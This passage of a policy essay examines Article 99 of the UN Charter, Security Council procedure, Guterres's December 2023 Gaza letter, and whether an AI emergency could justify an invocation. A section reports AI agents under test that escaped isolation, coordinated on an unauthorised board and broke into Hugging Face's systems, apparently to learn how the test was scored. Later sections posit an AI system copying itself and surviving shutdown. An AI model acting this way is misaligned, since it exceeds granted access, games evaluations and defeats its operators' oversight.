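Sievers and Daws counted Waldheim's letter as a case in which the Council ignored a Secretary-General's invocation of Article 99, but their later finding that he did not cite the article undercuts that reading. Without that letter, no Council President is known to have left an express invocation unanswered, although the three on record (the Congo, Tunisia and Gaza) are too few to prove much. All fifteen members would also have to go along with ignoring one, because any of them could demand a meeting under Rule 2.

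Rule 3 sets no deadline for the meeting. The Council met within hours over the Congo and after two days over both Tehran and Gaza. If an AI system were spreading through computer networks, most of the emergency could happen within two days. The rule also does not require a public meeting. The Council normally meets in public, but it can decide to meet in private.

### The agenda and the floor

Every Security Council meeting begins with the adoption of the agenda. Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019) explains that the Council adopts it without a vote unless a member objects. If the members cannot settle the objection among themselves, they hold a procedural vote, to which the veto does not apply. In the UN's early years, members sometimes disagreed about whether a question was procedural, but adding an item to the agenda is now treated as procedural.

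The necessary nine votes can still be hard to get. If seven members vote no or abstain, the meeting ends before any discussion of the matter. Procedural votes became rare after the Cold War, with only five between 1993 and 2013, but the Council held ten from 2014 to 2018, seven of them about the agenda. In one of these, in March 2018, a proposed briefing on Syria by the UN's human rights chief got eight votes, one short, and the meeting closed without him. A permanent member could therefore keep an AI emergency off the agenda, but only if at least six other members also voted no or abstained.

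Article 99 gives the Secretary-General a way to get the Security Council to consider a question, based on the Secretary-General's own description of it and usually with the Secretary-General as the first speaker. According to International Intrigue's *Guterres invokes Article 99 in the UN Charter* (2023), an invocation also gives the Secretary-General the right to speak to the Council without waiting for an invitation. This overstates the change, because Rule 22 already lets the Secretary-General make spoken or written statements on any question the Council is considering.

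The Council can also invite non-Council states whose interests the matter affects, under Rule 37, and people it considers competent to supply information, under Rule 39. Members could use Rule 39 to question the engineers who run a failing AI system, if the engineers agreed to come.

### From a meeting to a decision

Once the discussion begins, the Secretary-General has no further power to compel the Council. A resolution needs a draft, and only a member of the Council can put one to a vote. Any member can write the draft, but according to the handbook, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have divided most subjects among themselves since about 2010. The country in charge of a subject, known as the "penholder", typically agrees a text with the other two, then negotiates with China and Russia, and shows it to the ten elected members late in the process. A new kind of emergency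 would have no penholder, so some government would have to volunteer.

Any of the five permanent members can then veto the draft. Often the threat of a veto is enough to keep a draft from being tabled. The handbook calls this the "hidden" veto, and it does not appear in the voting statistics. The Council can settle for a presidential statement instead, but every member has to accept the wording. Over Lebanon in 1989, Pérez de Cuéllar and most members wanted a resolution, according to a New York Times report cited by JURIST, but Algeria reportedly held out for a statement because it did not want to seem critical of the Arab League's mediation. A meeting can also end without a resolution or a statement.

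Since 2022, General Assembly resolution 76/262 has required the Assembly's president to convene a debate within ten working days of any veto, and has invited the Security Council to send a report on it. In the debate, other UN members can discuss the vote and the permanent member can explain it, but the veto stands.

### Gaza before the letter

By 6 December 2023 the war between Israel and Hamas was two months old. Hamas and other Palestinian armed groups had attacked Israel on 7 October, killing about 1,200 people and taking some 250 hostages. Israel responded with massive airstrikes on the Gaza Strip and, from 27 October, a ground operation in the north. A seven-day pause in late November allowed 86 Israeli and 24 foreign hostages to leave Gaza. The pause collapsed on 1 December, and the Israeli army began a major offensive in the south. Palestinian officials counted at least 17,177 dead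 by 7 December, according to Security Council Report's *The Middle East, including the Palestinian Question* (2023).

The Council was already discussing the war in Gaza before the Secretary-General sent his letter. A United Nations (2024) review of the year's work lists eleven formal meetings on the question of Palestine between 16 October and 29 November, and members also discussed the war in closed consultations on 4 December.

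The meetings had produced little. Sievers and Daws count seven draft resolutions put to the vote before the letter, of which the Council adopted one. The UN's list shows five, probably because it leaves out two Russian amendments to a Brazilian draft, on which the Council voted separately on 18 October. The United States vetoed Brazil's draft, China and Russia vetoed an American one, and two Russian drafts did not get enough votes. The Council adopted the fifth on 15 November as Resolution 2712. It called for "urgent and extended humanitarian pauses and corridors" and the release of all hostages, and asked Guterres for options to monitor whether the parties complied.

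One of the Russian amendments on 18 October had demanded a ceasefire. Seven members voted for it: Brazil, China, Gabon, Mozambique, Russia, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It was two short of the nine votes it needed, so the American vote against it made no difference.

### What Guterres wrote

Guterres opened his Gaza letter to the Security Council's President, Ecuador's ambassador, by saying he was writing "under Article 99 of the United Nations Charter". Hammarskjöld had cited the article only in speeches to the Council, so Guterres was the first Secretary-General to clearly invoke it in writing.

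The sentence then departs from the Charter's wording. Article 99 refers to a matter that "may threaten" international peace and security, but Guterres wrote, in the text circulated by the United Nations (2023), of a matter which in his opinion "may aggravate existing threats" to it. With this change he acknowledged that the Council was already dealing with the war, and he had an answer to anyone who held that Article 99 was only for new matters. He claimed that a threat the Council already knew about was about to get worse, and he was specific about how.

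He warned that the aid system could collapse. Only 14 of Gaza's 36 hospitals were even partly working, about 80 per cent of the population had fled their homes, and at least 130 staff of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, had died. He expected public order to "completely break down soon", which would make even limited aid impossible. After that he foresaw epidemics and pressure for mass displacement into neighbouring countries. The risk of displacement connected a humanitarian disaster inside one territory to peace between states. Much of the evidence came from UN staff, who were running the shelters and trying to deliver the aid.

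The letter's closing appeal is close to the one Guterres made over Myanmar in 2017. In both, he wrote of the international community's responsibility to prevent further escalation and urged the Council's members to "press" to avoid or avert a "humanitarian catastrophe". In 2023 he also repeated the call for a humanitarian ceasefire that he had been making for weeks.

Unlike Waldheim in 1979 and Pérez de Cuéllar in 1989, Guterres did not ask for a meeting in his letter. Rule 3 made the request unnecessary because he had named Article 99. His spokesperson called the step a "dramatic constitutional move" and said Guterres hoped it would put more pressure on the Council, and on governments generally, to demand a ceasefire. The Council was already meeting, so Guterres, like Hammarskjöld over Tunisia, wanted it to act.

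### The two meetings of 8 December

Ecuador scheduled the meeting for the morning of Friday 8 December. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East, including the Palestinian question* (2023), the President opened it at 10.05 and the Council adopted the agenda with no vote recorded. The agenda listed one document, the Secretary-General's letter. Egypt, Indonesia, Israel and Qatar attended under Rule 37, and the observer of Palestine and a representative of the European Union also took part.

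Guterres told the Council, which had convened in response to his letter, that he had invoked Article 99 "because we are at a breaking point". He added that in the three days before he wrote, the UN had managed to distribute aid in only one of Gaza's five governorates. His head of security had advised him that evacuation was the only way left to reduce the risk to UN staff. He said the conflict had already spread to the West Bank, Lebanon, Syria, Iraq and Yemen. He called his use of the article "unprecedented", which was an exaggeration, and appealed for an immediate humanitarian ceasefire.

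The UAE, then the Arab member of the Council, had been preparing a draft resolution for some time. It sent the text to the other members on 6 December, shortly after Guterres's letter, and gave them until the next morning to comment. On the afternoon of 7 December it circulated a revised version under the "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a member objects by a deadline. The United Kingdom and the United States objected, but the UAE still put the draft into its final form for voting.

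In the short text, the Council, "[t]aking note of and acting upon" the Secretary-General's letter, would have demanded an immediate humanitarian ceasefire, the unconditional release of all hostages and access for aid. According to Security Council Report, the two objectors wanted to replace the ceasefire demand. Britain proposed a call for "another urgent humanitarian truce", and the United States wanted the Council to encourage efforts to bring back humanitarian pauses. Both also wanted the Council to condemn the Hamas attacks.

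The Council voted that afternoon, at a second meeting whose agenda did not list the letter. Thirteen members voted for the draft, including China, France and Russia, while the United Kingdom abstained and the United States vetoed it. The UAE's representative told the Council that at least 97 states had co-sponsored it within 24 hours, according to a United Nations (2023) press release on the vote.

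Robert Wood, for the United States, complained that the process had been rushed and that nearly all of his country's suggestions had been ignored. He objected that the draft neither condemned the attack of 7 October nor acknowledged Israel's right to defend itself. His main argument was that a ceasefire would "simply leave Hamas in place, able to regroup". Barbara Woodward, for the United Kingdom, said she could not support a text that did not condemn Hamas's atrocities. Some countries that voted in favour shared part of this criticism. France regretted that the Council had not condemned the attacks, and Ghana thought the resolution could have done so. Switzerland said it understood a humanitarian ceasefire as a time-limited pause that did not affect Israel's right to defend itself.

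### After the veto

The Council sent the Assembly its report on the veto on 11 December. The next day, in an emergency special session, the Assembly adopted a resolution demanding an immediate humanitarian ceasefire by 153 votes to 10, with 23 abstentions. The resolution drew largely on the UAE's draft, according to Security Council Report's *The Middle East, including the Palestinian Question* (2024). In late October, 121 states had supported a milder call for a truce. The December resolution had the support of most of the world's governments, but as a recommendation it did not bind Israel or Hamas.

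The UAE then returned to the Council with a draft resolution on aid. After four days of postponements, the Council adopted it on 22 December as Resolution 2720, with Russia and the United States abstaining. The resolution asked Guterres to appoint a coordinator for humanitarian aid and reconstruction in Gaza. The United Nations' *UN Security Council in Review* (2023) records that the United States vetoed an oral amendment the same day. Russia had proposed the amendment to restore a call to suspend hostilities.

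The table lists the main votes on a ceasefire and its terms, from the October amendment to the Council's endorsement of the second ceasefire two years later.

| Date | Text | For–against–abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | Russian amendment calling for a humanitarian ceasefire | 7–1–7 | Too few votes |
| 8 December 2023 | UAE draft demanding a humanitarian ceasefire | 13–1–1 | US veto |
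| 12 December 2023 | General Assembly resolution demanding a humanitarian ceasefire | 153–10–23 | Adopted, not binding |
| 22 December 2023 | Resolution 2720, on aid | 13–0–2 | Adopted |
| 20 February 2024 | Algerian draft demanding a humanitarian ceasefire | 13–1–1 | US veto |
| 22 March 2024 | US draft on the need for a ceasefire, linked to hostage talks | 11–3–1 | Chinese and Russian vetoes |
| 25 March 2024 | Resolution 2728, demanding a ceasefire for the month of Ramadan | 14–0–1 | Adopted; US abstained |
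| 10 June 2024 | Resolution 2735, backing a three-phase ceasefire plan | 14–0–1 | Adopted; Russia abstained |
| 20 November 2024 | Elected members' draft demanding a ceasefire | 14–1–0 | US veto |
| 4 June 2025 | Elected members' draft demanding a ceasefire | 14–1–0 | US veto |
| 18 September 2025 | Elected members' draft demanding a ceasefire | 14–1–0 | US veto |
| 17 November 2025 | Resolution 2803, endorsing President Trump's plan for Gaza | 13–0–2 | Adopted; China and Russia abstained |

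On 25 March 2024, fifteen weeks after Guterres's letter, the United States abstained and the Council demanded a ceasefire for the first time, but the fighting continued.

A ceasefire took hold only on 19 January 2025, after talks mediated by Qatar, Egypt and the United States. It broadly followed the three phases that the Council had backed in June 2024. Israel resumed large-scale strikes on 18 March 2025. Another ceasefire, under a plan by President Trump, began on 10 October 2025, and the Council endorsed the plan five weeks later. Both ceasefire agreements came from mediation outside the Council.

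Even then the violence did not stop completely. In May, Guterres told the Council of "constant violations of the ceasefire in Gaza" (Aydogan, *UN chief warns UN Charter principles under 'profound strain' amid rising conflicts*, 2026). In July, he spoke to the Council of the "so-called ceasefire" (WAM, *UN Secretary-General calls on Security Council to intensify efforts to settle disputes*, 2026).

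### Israel's objections and other states' support

The letter infuriated Israel's government. Eli Cohen, the foreign minister, accused Guterres of supporting Hamas and asked for his resignation, according to *JUSTICE*, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists. Gilad Erdan, the ambassador to the UN, said that the Secretary-General had reached "a new moral low". In a reply quoted by International Intrigue, he also argued that Guterres's positions prolonged the war by giving Hamas hope that outside pressure would end the fighting and let it survive. The United States made a similar argument against the draft resolution. If the argument was right, the letter itself could have made the situation worse, which is a fair objection to any public alert during a war. The letter did, however, condemn the Hamas attacks and demand the immediate release of the hostages.

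Erdan also asked why Guterres had not used Article 99 over Russia's war against Ukraine. In Gaza, Guterres was reporting that the UN's own aid operation was about to fail and that more UN staff had died than in any earlier conflict. This explains the difference better than the Council's existing involvement does. Governments had brought Ukraine to the Council at once and it had met on the war repeatedly, so an invocation would have added little, but the same was true of Gaza.

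The charge of inconsistency is harder to answer in the case of Sudan. Sievers and Daws record some unease that Guterres had not also acted over the war there, which was getting much less of the Council's time. If Article 99 is meant to draw attention to what the Council neglects, Sudan had a stronger claim than Gaza in December 2023.

Most governments that spoke supported Guterres. Many speakers at the morning meeting thanked him for his initiative, and Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden published a joint letter the next day backing his use of the article. Sievers and Daws note that a "strikingly large number" of states praised it in the Assembly's debates on the veto. Gabon's ambassador, speaking after the vote, regretted that the Council had not responded to the Secretary-General's call. Governments risked little by supporting him, since most already wanted a ceasefire. Still,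 their support showed that a Secretary-General who angers one government and opposes the policy of a permanent member can keep the confidence of the wider membership.

### What the letter changed

JURIST concluded within days that Article 99 had "failed woefully" in this war, and said this was the only time the Council had not responded positively to an explicit invocation. The verdict is fair with regard to the ceasefire that Guterres asked for. The letter obliged the Council to meet, but a permanent member then blocked the decision. The earlier successes owed much to circumstances. International Intrigue observed that previous Secretaries-General had been "pushing on an open door", as Hammarskjöld was over the Congo.

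The letter probably did not change whether the Council met. Security Council Report understood that Russia and the UAE had each separately asked for a meeting, and either request would have obliged the President to call one under Rule 2. The UAE was already working on its draft resolution. The war had resumed on 1 December, and the death toll was rising quickly. Without the letter, the Council would very likely have met on Gaza within days and voted on a ceasefire soon afterwards, and the United States would have vetoed it.

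The timing and wording of the UAE's draft resolution are the best evidence that the letter had an effect. Han (2023), in *UN Secretary-General Explicitly Invokes Article 99 Regarding Situation in Gaza*, had suggested that the letter might prompt the Council to return to proposals that had already failed. The UAE circulated its draft within hours of the letter and presented the demand for a ceasefire as the Council's response to the Secretary-General's warning. This made it easier for governments to support the text without appearing to side with its Arab sponsors, which may help explain how it gained 97 co-sponsors in a day.

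Albania, Ecuador, France, Ghana, Japan and Malta did not support the call for a ceasefire on 18 October, but all six voted for one on 8 December, after the letter. France was already calling for a truce that would lead to a ceasefire before Guterres wrote. The letter may have helped persuade some of the others, but its influence cannot be separated from that of events by comparing the two votes. They were seven weeks of war apart, and the October proposal came from Russia, whose own invasion of Ukraine made it an awkward sponsor.

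Guterres's choice of request also mattered. He used the invocation to call for a ceasefire, and the United States had firmly opposed any such call. Two weeks later, the Council adopted a resolution on aid, the subject of most of his letter, with thirteen votes in favour and no veto. If he had asked only for better access and protection for aid workers, the Council might have acted on 8 December. But he told the Council that the fighting had made effective aid delivery impossible, so by his account that request would have been too small.

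The Gaza case therefore shows little about whether Article 99 can get the Council to meet, because the Council was already meeting about the war and two governments had asked for another session. The article would make more difference in an AI emergency that no government had raised. The Secretary-General's letter could then be the only reason the Council met, and the first few hours of discussion would depend on its contents. Gaza shows much more about what happens after the Council meets. Thirteen votes, nearly a hundred co-sponsors and the use of a rarely invoked article did not change the position of a permanent member that had decided to protect an ally's freedom to act. A permanent member might protect its own companies' AI systems in the same way.

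### Since Gaza

Guterres's letter did not make invocations routine. Sievers and Daws's June 2026 survey lists none after December 2023, despite the continuing war in Sudan and a war in the Gulf that began at the end of February 2026. There seem to have been none since the survey either, as of early October 2026. Guterres has spoken to the Council about these conflicts in ordinary meetings, where Rule 22 allows him to speak. His term ends on 31 December 2026.

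## Could an AI emergency be a matter that "may threaten" peace?

Every crisis in the Article 99 record, from Korea to Gaza, had identifiable sides, but an AI emergency might not. It could start on a company's computers, without any government intending harm, and reach other countries before anyone knew whom to blame. Whether the Secretary-General could raise it under Article 99 depends on how far "any matter" and "may threaten" extend beyond armed conflict.

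### Possible, likely and actual threats

The Charter sets a different threshold for each route to the Council. Under Article 34 the Council may investigate a dispute, or a situation that "might lead to international friction or give rise to a dispute", to determine whether its continuing is "likely to endanger" international peace and security. Article 35 lets states bring the same kinds of disputes and situations to the Council. The earliest cases in *Article 35*, the United Nations' study of how its bodies have applied that article, date from 1946 and concern Iran, a Ukrainian complaint against Greece, and Allied troops on non-enemy territory. In each, one government complained about another's conduct.

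The General Assembly can also call the Council's attention to a danger, but the United Nations yearbook for 1946–47 describes this power more narrowly than the Secretary-General's. The Assembly may refer "situations" that are "likely to endanger" peace, while the Secretary-General may raise "any matter" that "may threaten" it.

Article 39 sets the highest threshold, requiring the Council to determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. That finding allows the Council to impose sanctions or authorise force, so it makes sense that the veto applies to it. An Article 99 letter leads only to a meeting, which is a good reason for a much lower threshold. The Secretary-General does not have to predict what the Council would find under Article 39 or wait for its finding.

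The Council's two best-known resolutions on disease use different thresholds. In September 2014 it determined that the unprecedented spread of Ebola in Africa was "a threat to international peace and security", which is the language of Article 39, although the resolution does not cite it. On COVID-19, Resolution 2532 of July 2020 used the weaker phrase "likely to endanger". *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, a legal analysis for the European Society of International Law, classifies the resolution as a recommendation under Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes. It criticises the Council for not making a binding decision under Chapter VII, since few fighters complied with the call for a ceasefire. If an epidemic can be an actual threat or a likely danger to peace, it can also be a possible threat, which is all that Article 99 requires.

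### The argument that Article 99 is only for conflicts

Some governments would read the article more narrowly, as a power to warn of crises between or within states. Its history gives this reading some support. In 1943 Lord Cranborne, a British minister, proposed that the head of the future organisation should be able to raise dangerous developments, to warn members "before an aggressor has time to gird himself for war" (quoted in Dorn). He was thinking of small countries that had been too embarrassed to accuse their neighbours at the League of Nations, and of alarms that came too late to prevent fighting.

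The Council's own endorsements of the article also concern conflict. Security Council Report traces them to Resolution 1366 of 2001, on conflict prevention. In Resolution 2171 of August 2014, the Council repeated the article's full wording when it encouraged the Secretary-General to bring to its attention "any matter" that might threaten peace, but that resolution was also about preventing conflict. After reviewing the whole record, Sievers and Daws conclude that each decision to act under the article arose from concern about "a particular conflict".

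A government might also reasonably prefer to deal with disease, pollution or software in bodies where every state has a seat and the staff know the subject, because the Council is small and its particular powers are sanctions and force. Several Council members took a similar position when Estonia proposed a press statement on COVID-19 in March 2020. They held that it went beyond the Council's mandate, according to Security Council Report's *International Peace and Security, and Pandemics* (2020).

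Secretaries-General appear to have used Article 99 only for conflicts and political crises. Ban Ki-moon's 2014 letter on Ebola forwarded an appeal from the presidents of Sierra Leone, Liberia and Guinea, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 September 2014 from the Secretary-General* (2014). Three days later, in *Secretary-General's Remarks to the Security Council on Ebola*, Ban (2014) thanked the United States for convening the meeting and did not mention the article. In March 2020, PassBlue (2020) published a call for Guterres to invoke it over COVID-19. He instead briefed a closed Council meeting in April, which the ten elected members had pressed for, according to Inquirer's *UN chief warns COVID-19 threatens global peace and security*. He told the Council that the pandemic "poses a significant threat to the maintenance of international peace and security"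 (UN News, *COVID-19 threatening global peace and security, UN chief warns*). That wording is stronger than "may threaten", but he did not invoke the article. Guterres also spoke about the risks climate change poses to peace at a high-level Council debate (UN News, 2021), so he did not need the article to get a hearing.

The narrow reading therefore describes past practice accurately but is weaker as an interpretation of the Charter. Cranborne was explaining why an official should have the power. The drafters could have limited the power to aggression or disputes, as they did elsewhere, but they wrote "any matter". The Council later voted unanimously to treat a virus as a threat to peace, four weeks after encouraging the Secretary-General to use Article 99. Still, the opponents are right that a danger can be very serious without threatening peace.

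### Connecting a danger to peace

Resolution 2177, on Ebola, shows how to make that connection for a danger that starts without violence. *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (United Nations, 2014) includes the full text. The Council reasoned that the outbreak was already undermining the stability of countries emerging from war and could reverse their recovery. It warned that, unless contained, the outbreak could lead to civil unrest, social tensions and a worse political and security climate. It also recognised that the governments concerned might be unable to handle the disease. The American representative said that 130 countries had co-sponsored the resolution, a record at the time. Guterres made a similar argument in April 2020, warning that the COVID-19 pandemic could increase social unrest and violence.

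The Secretary-General would need to make the same kind of argument about an AI emergency, showing how the system's actions could lead to violence, coercion between states or a breakdown of order. A large death toll would make this argument easier, but it would still be needed.

The Secretary-General would also have to decide how much evidence was enough. Dorn suggests measuring a warning by how early it comes, how strong it is and how confident the person issuing it can be. A warning that comes too early may be wrong, and governments may dismiss one that sounds too catastrophic. He considers one to six months' notice desirable for most conflicts. In an AI emergency there might be only days or hours, so a Secretary-General who insisted on the usual level of confidence would often act too late.

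The cases below are in rough order of gravity. Only the Hugging Face breach has happened.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by itself using software tools, and OpenAI was testing these agents' hacking ability. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

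METR, a research group that tests advanced AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In METR's view, the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers.

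The breach fits the definition of a loss-of-control incident, an event in which an AI system acts outside the authority its operators gave it and they cannot promptly stop it. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended. The breach is not an AI emergency in the sense used here, because its direct victim was one company and it caused no evident serious harm across borders.

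The international element was also weak. Hugging Face has users in many countries, but both companies have their headquarters in the United States, and the attack came out of a private test. No government had an obvious grievance against another. The attack was clearly a "matter" under Article 99, but it was hard to say how it threatened peace. A Secretary-General could still have raised it, since the article leaves that judgment to him, but he would have had to argue from what such agents might do next.

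That argument would have had some force. For at least four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, even OpenAI had not identified its agents as the attackers. If the agents had broken into another country's defence ministry or an electricity company there, its government would have spent those days looking for a culprit and might well have suspected a rival state. A wrong accusation could be as dangerous to peace as the intrusion itself.

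The certainty a Secretary-General would have needed to issue a warning changed over the summer. In mid-July, a warning would have rested on little more than the fact of a break-in. By the end of August the facts were much clearer, but the attack was long over. A letter then would have been about a general weakness in how companies contain their systems, a subject better suited to a debate than an alert.

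### An attack on another country's infrastructure

One possible emergency is the use of AI to shut down another country's power grid, hospitals or water supply. Guterres warned the Council in September 2025 that AI-enabled cyberattacks can disrupt critical infrastructure in minutes (United Nations, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*). In 2023 he told it that AI would have very serious consequences for peace if it became primarily a weapon for such purposes (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for AI ‘that bridges divides’, rather than pushing us apart*, 2023).

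This case fits Article 99 easily because the attack crosses a border, people may die, and the victim may claim a right to defend itself by force. Governments disagree about when a cyberattack counts as an armed attack under the Charter, which adds to the danger because the attacker may not expect the victim's response. But any state could also bring the case to the Council under Article 35, as a dispute or a situation that might lead to one, so the Secretary-General's broader power adds little unless the victim prefers to stay quiet.

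The use of AI makes almost no difference to whether the attack may threaten peace, since the same damage by human hackers would threaten it just as much. AI matters because it may make attacks faster, larger or harder to trace. A Secretary-General could raise the matter without proving that the attackers had used AI.

An Article 99 letter about a cyberattack would not need to name the attacker. Hammarskjöld obtained a Security Council meeting on the Congo while declining to judge the legality of Belgium's intervention. A Secretary-General could likewise describe the damage, say that its origin was unknown and ask governments not to retaliate until investigators had established the facts. The letter would need solid evidence that the damage was serious and probably came from abroad, but naming a state would require far more.

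The harder question is how severe the attack has to be. Poland's president told the Council in the same debate that his country had recorded more than 100,000 confirmed incidents in 2024 alone, in a campaign he blamed mainly on Russia. If every one of these might threaten peace, the Secretary-General could invoke Article 99 hundreds of times a day. States tolerate a great deal of hacking without treating it as a step towards war. A sensible Secretary-General would look for sustained damage to services that lives depend on, or for signs that the victim was preparing to respond with force, though neither condition appears in the Charter.

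### A system that no state directs

The next case is an AI system that copies itself onto computers in many countries and keeps running after its developer tries to shut it down. No government sent it or can recall it. It might be stealing computing power, interfering with payments or damaging the networks it enters, and its operators cannot predict what it will do next.

The phrase "any matter" is most important in this case, because there is nobody to accuse and so no dispute. A state could probably still bring the case under Article 35 as a situation that might lead to friction, but it would have to explain the friction. The Secretary-General could start from the spread itself, which is an international problem because each government controls only the machines on its own territory. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council in September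 2026 that the wider danger was one that "none can contain alone", as The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reported.

Whether the spread of an AI system threatens peace depends on how governments react. One government may think the system is another's weapon. It may demand that a neighbour switch off a data centre and, if the neighbour refuses, try to sabotage the data centre. Governments may also cut their network connections with one another, which could interrupt trade, medical supplies and military communications when governments most need to talk. The Security Council reasoned similarly about Ebola, which mattered for peace because of the unrest and isolation it caused.

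Ebola is also the better model for the evidence required. In 2014 Ban reported that cases were doubling every three weeks. At that rate, waiting was dangerous even though nobody could say how far the disease would spread. With a spreading AI system, the Secretary-General would need good evidence that it was running in several countries and that its operators had failed to stop it, but the eventual damage could remain uncertain. A letter would be premature if the copies were few, idle, or easy to delete.

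Two permanent members of the Council seem to accept that some AI incidents could threaten peace. Before their leaders met in September 2026, the United States and China discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to The Times of Israel. National security is a narrower concern than international peace, but a government that wants early notice of such incidents would find it awkward to argue that the Council should not hear about them.

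### An AI-assisted biological attack

Bengio's 2025 list of AI risks for the Council included help in making biological weapons. If a small group used an AI system to produce and release a pathogen, the outbreak would be an international matter once infected people crossed a border, or perhaps earlier if the group had worked from several countries.

The threshold is easier to meet here than in any of the earlier cases. The Council has found that a natural outbreak threatened peace, so it would be hard to argue that a deliberate one could not. The Secretary-General's office has also dealt with weapons of this kind before. According to Dorn, Pérez de Cuéllar relied on his authority under Article 99 to investigate Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the war with Iran. He preferred that authority to a General Assembly resolution on the subject, which many states had not supported.

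Deciding which fact to report would be difficult. Doctors might confirm the outbreak within days, but proof that somebody had caused it could take months, and proof that AI had helped could take longer or never come. A Secretary-General who waited for proof of AI's role would have misunderstood Article 99, since the outbreak alone might be enough to invoke it. Announcing a deliberate attack on weak evidence could do harm, because frightened governments would look for a state to blame. The safest course would be to write to the Council about the outbreak, say that its cause was under investigation, and mention AI only if there was strong evidence that it had helped.

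The question is harder when there is no outbreak. Police might find a group with an AI-generated plan to cause one and some of the materials, which would still be a specific danger. But a company might announce only that its newest system could guide an amateur through the whole process. No one would yet have misused that ability, and Article 99 does not specify whether an ability is a threat.

### A false alarm in nuclear command

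An AI system that analyses satellite and radar data for a nuclear-armed state might report incoming missiles that do not exist. Of all these cases, this one has the most direct link to peace, because it could start a war between nuclear-armed states that neither side wanted. Guterres told the Council in 2025 that decisions on the use of nuclear weapons must rest with humans. In the same debate, Pakistan's defence minister warned that AI shortens the time for decisions and so leaves less room for diplomacy.

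Such an alarm clearly falls within the article. But an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and the fastest Council meeting on record came within hours of the Secretary-General's letter, so Article 99 would be too slow to help during the alarm itself. A public letter could make matters worse if one side took it as a sign that the other was preparing to launch, so a Secretary-General who heard of the alarm in time would do better to telephone both governments.

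Article 99 covers matters that "may threaten" peace, so it could still apply after a false alarm has ended, but only if the alarm could happen again, for instance because the same system remains in use or because the other side has put its forces on alert in response. The Secretary-General would need credible evidence that the alarm had happened and some reason to think that the fault remained. The state concerned would hold nearly all of that evidence and would have strong reasons to deny it. Given what is at stake, moderate confidence should be enough to raise the matter with the governments privately, but sending a formal letter on the same evidence would be much riskier.

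### A system that nobody has built yet

In the last case, engineers at a leading company warn the Secretary-General that the system they plan to train next year may escape human control. The system does not exist yet, so it has harmed nobody, and everything they describe is happening in one country.

The literal wording covers an AI emergency, because "may threaten" has no time limit or minimum probability. Prominent people have told the Council that the possibility is real. Bengio said in 2025 that AI could surpass humans at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists did not know how to design systems that would always follow instructions. In September 2026 he called the dangers "real and imminent". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told the same meeting that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity.

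In December 2024 Guterres told the Council that delay in setting international limits on AI could increase the risks to peace and security (UN Geneva, *Humanity’s fate can’t be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council*, 2024). If his opinion were all that mattered, AI in general would have qualified under Article 99 for years, and so would climate change, on which he has said much the same. Security Council Report (2021) treats climate change as an awkward fit for the Council, partly because it is uncertain how climate change leads to conflict. The link from an unbuilt AI system to war is even more uncertain, because there is no past experience to study.

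The phrase "may threaten" does not separate an emergency from a serious long-term problem. It sets no threshold for how likely the threat must be, how soon it must come or how many further events must happen first, so the distinction has to rest on other considerations. A warning about a particular system, with a date and test results from its developers, gives the Council new information to discuss. A general warning that AI may one day become uncontrollable adds nothing new, and the Secretary-General can give it in an ordinary debate.

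A stronger argument for using Article 99 does not depend on whether the system would really escape. A rival government might believe it would, or might fear that the system would work perfectly and give its owner a decisive military advantage. Either belief could tempt that government to sabotage the project or threaten force before the system is finished. The Secretary-General would then be reporting a confrontation between states, and would need evidence of their intentions more than of the technology. Even those who think Article 99 is only for conflicts would find it hard to object.

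Without such evidence, a letter would rest on a prediction that experts and governments dispute. Dorn accepts that warnings can come years ahead, as in Kosovo, where they came almost a decade before the violence escalated in 1998. But those warnings concerned a known place with known grievances. In the 2025 debate, the American representative listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that endanger progress. A government with that view could say that the letter concerned technology policy, not peace. The Charter does not settle that argument, but the President of the Council would still have to call the meeting.

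## What a Secretary-General could know about an AI emergency

The President of the Council has to call a meeting after any Article 99 letter, however weak its evidence, so the Secretary-General alone decides when the facts are good enough to send one. Hammarskjöld chose not to invoke the article in the Laos crisis of 1959, partly because he did not know enough to judge the situation. In an AI emergency, the first evidence would probably be in a company's computer logs, which the company might not have looked at yet.

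### Staff in the field, governments and inspectors

The best-informed warnings came from Secretaries-General who already had people in place. Hammarskjöld had Bunche in the Congo, Lie could cable a UN commission in Korea, and Guterres's letter on Gaza drew on the aid workers whose operation was collapsing. Each could check governments' claims against reports from UN staff.

Secretaries-General also send special representatives and envoys, senior officials who mediate in a conflict and report back. Governments supply much of the rest of the information, usually when doing so serves their interests. The American official who telephoned Lie at midnight about Korea represented a government that wanted the Council to act.

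For chemical and biological weapons, the Secretary-General can go further and send inspectors. In 1987 the General Assembly asked him to investigate any possible use of these weapons reported by a member state, and the Council endorsed the arrangement in 1988. Ban Ki-moon used it in Syria in 2013. His inspectors were already in Damascus when rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta on 21 August, and on 16 September they confirmed that sarin had been used. Their instructions did not include determining who had fired the rockets.

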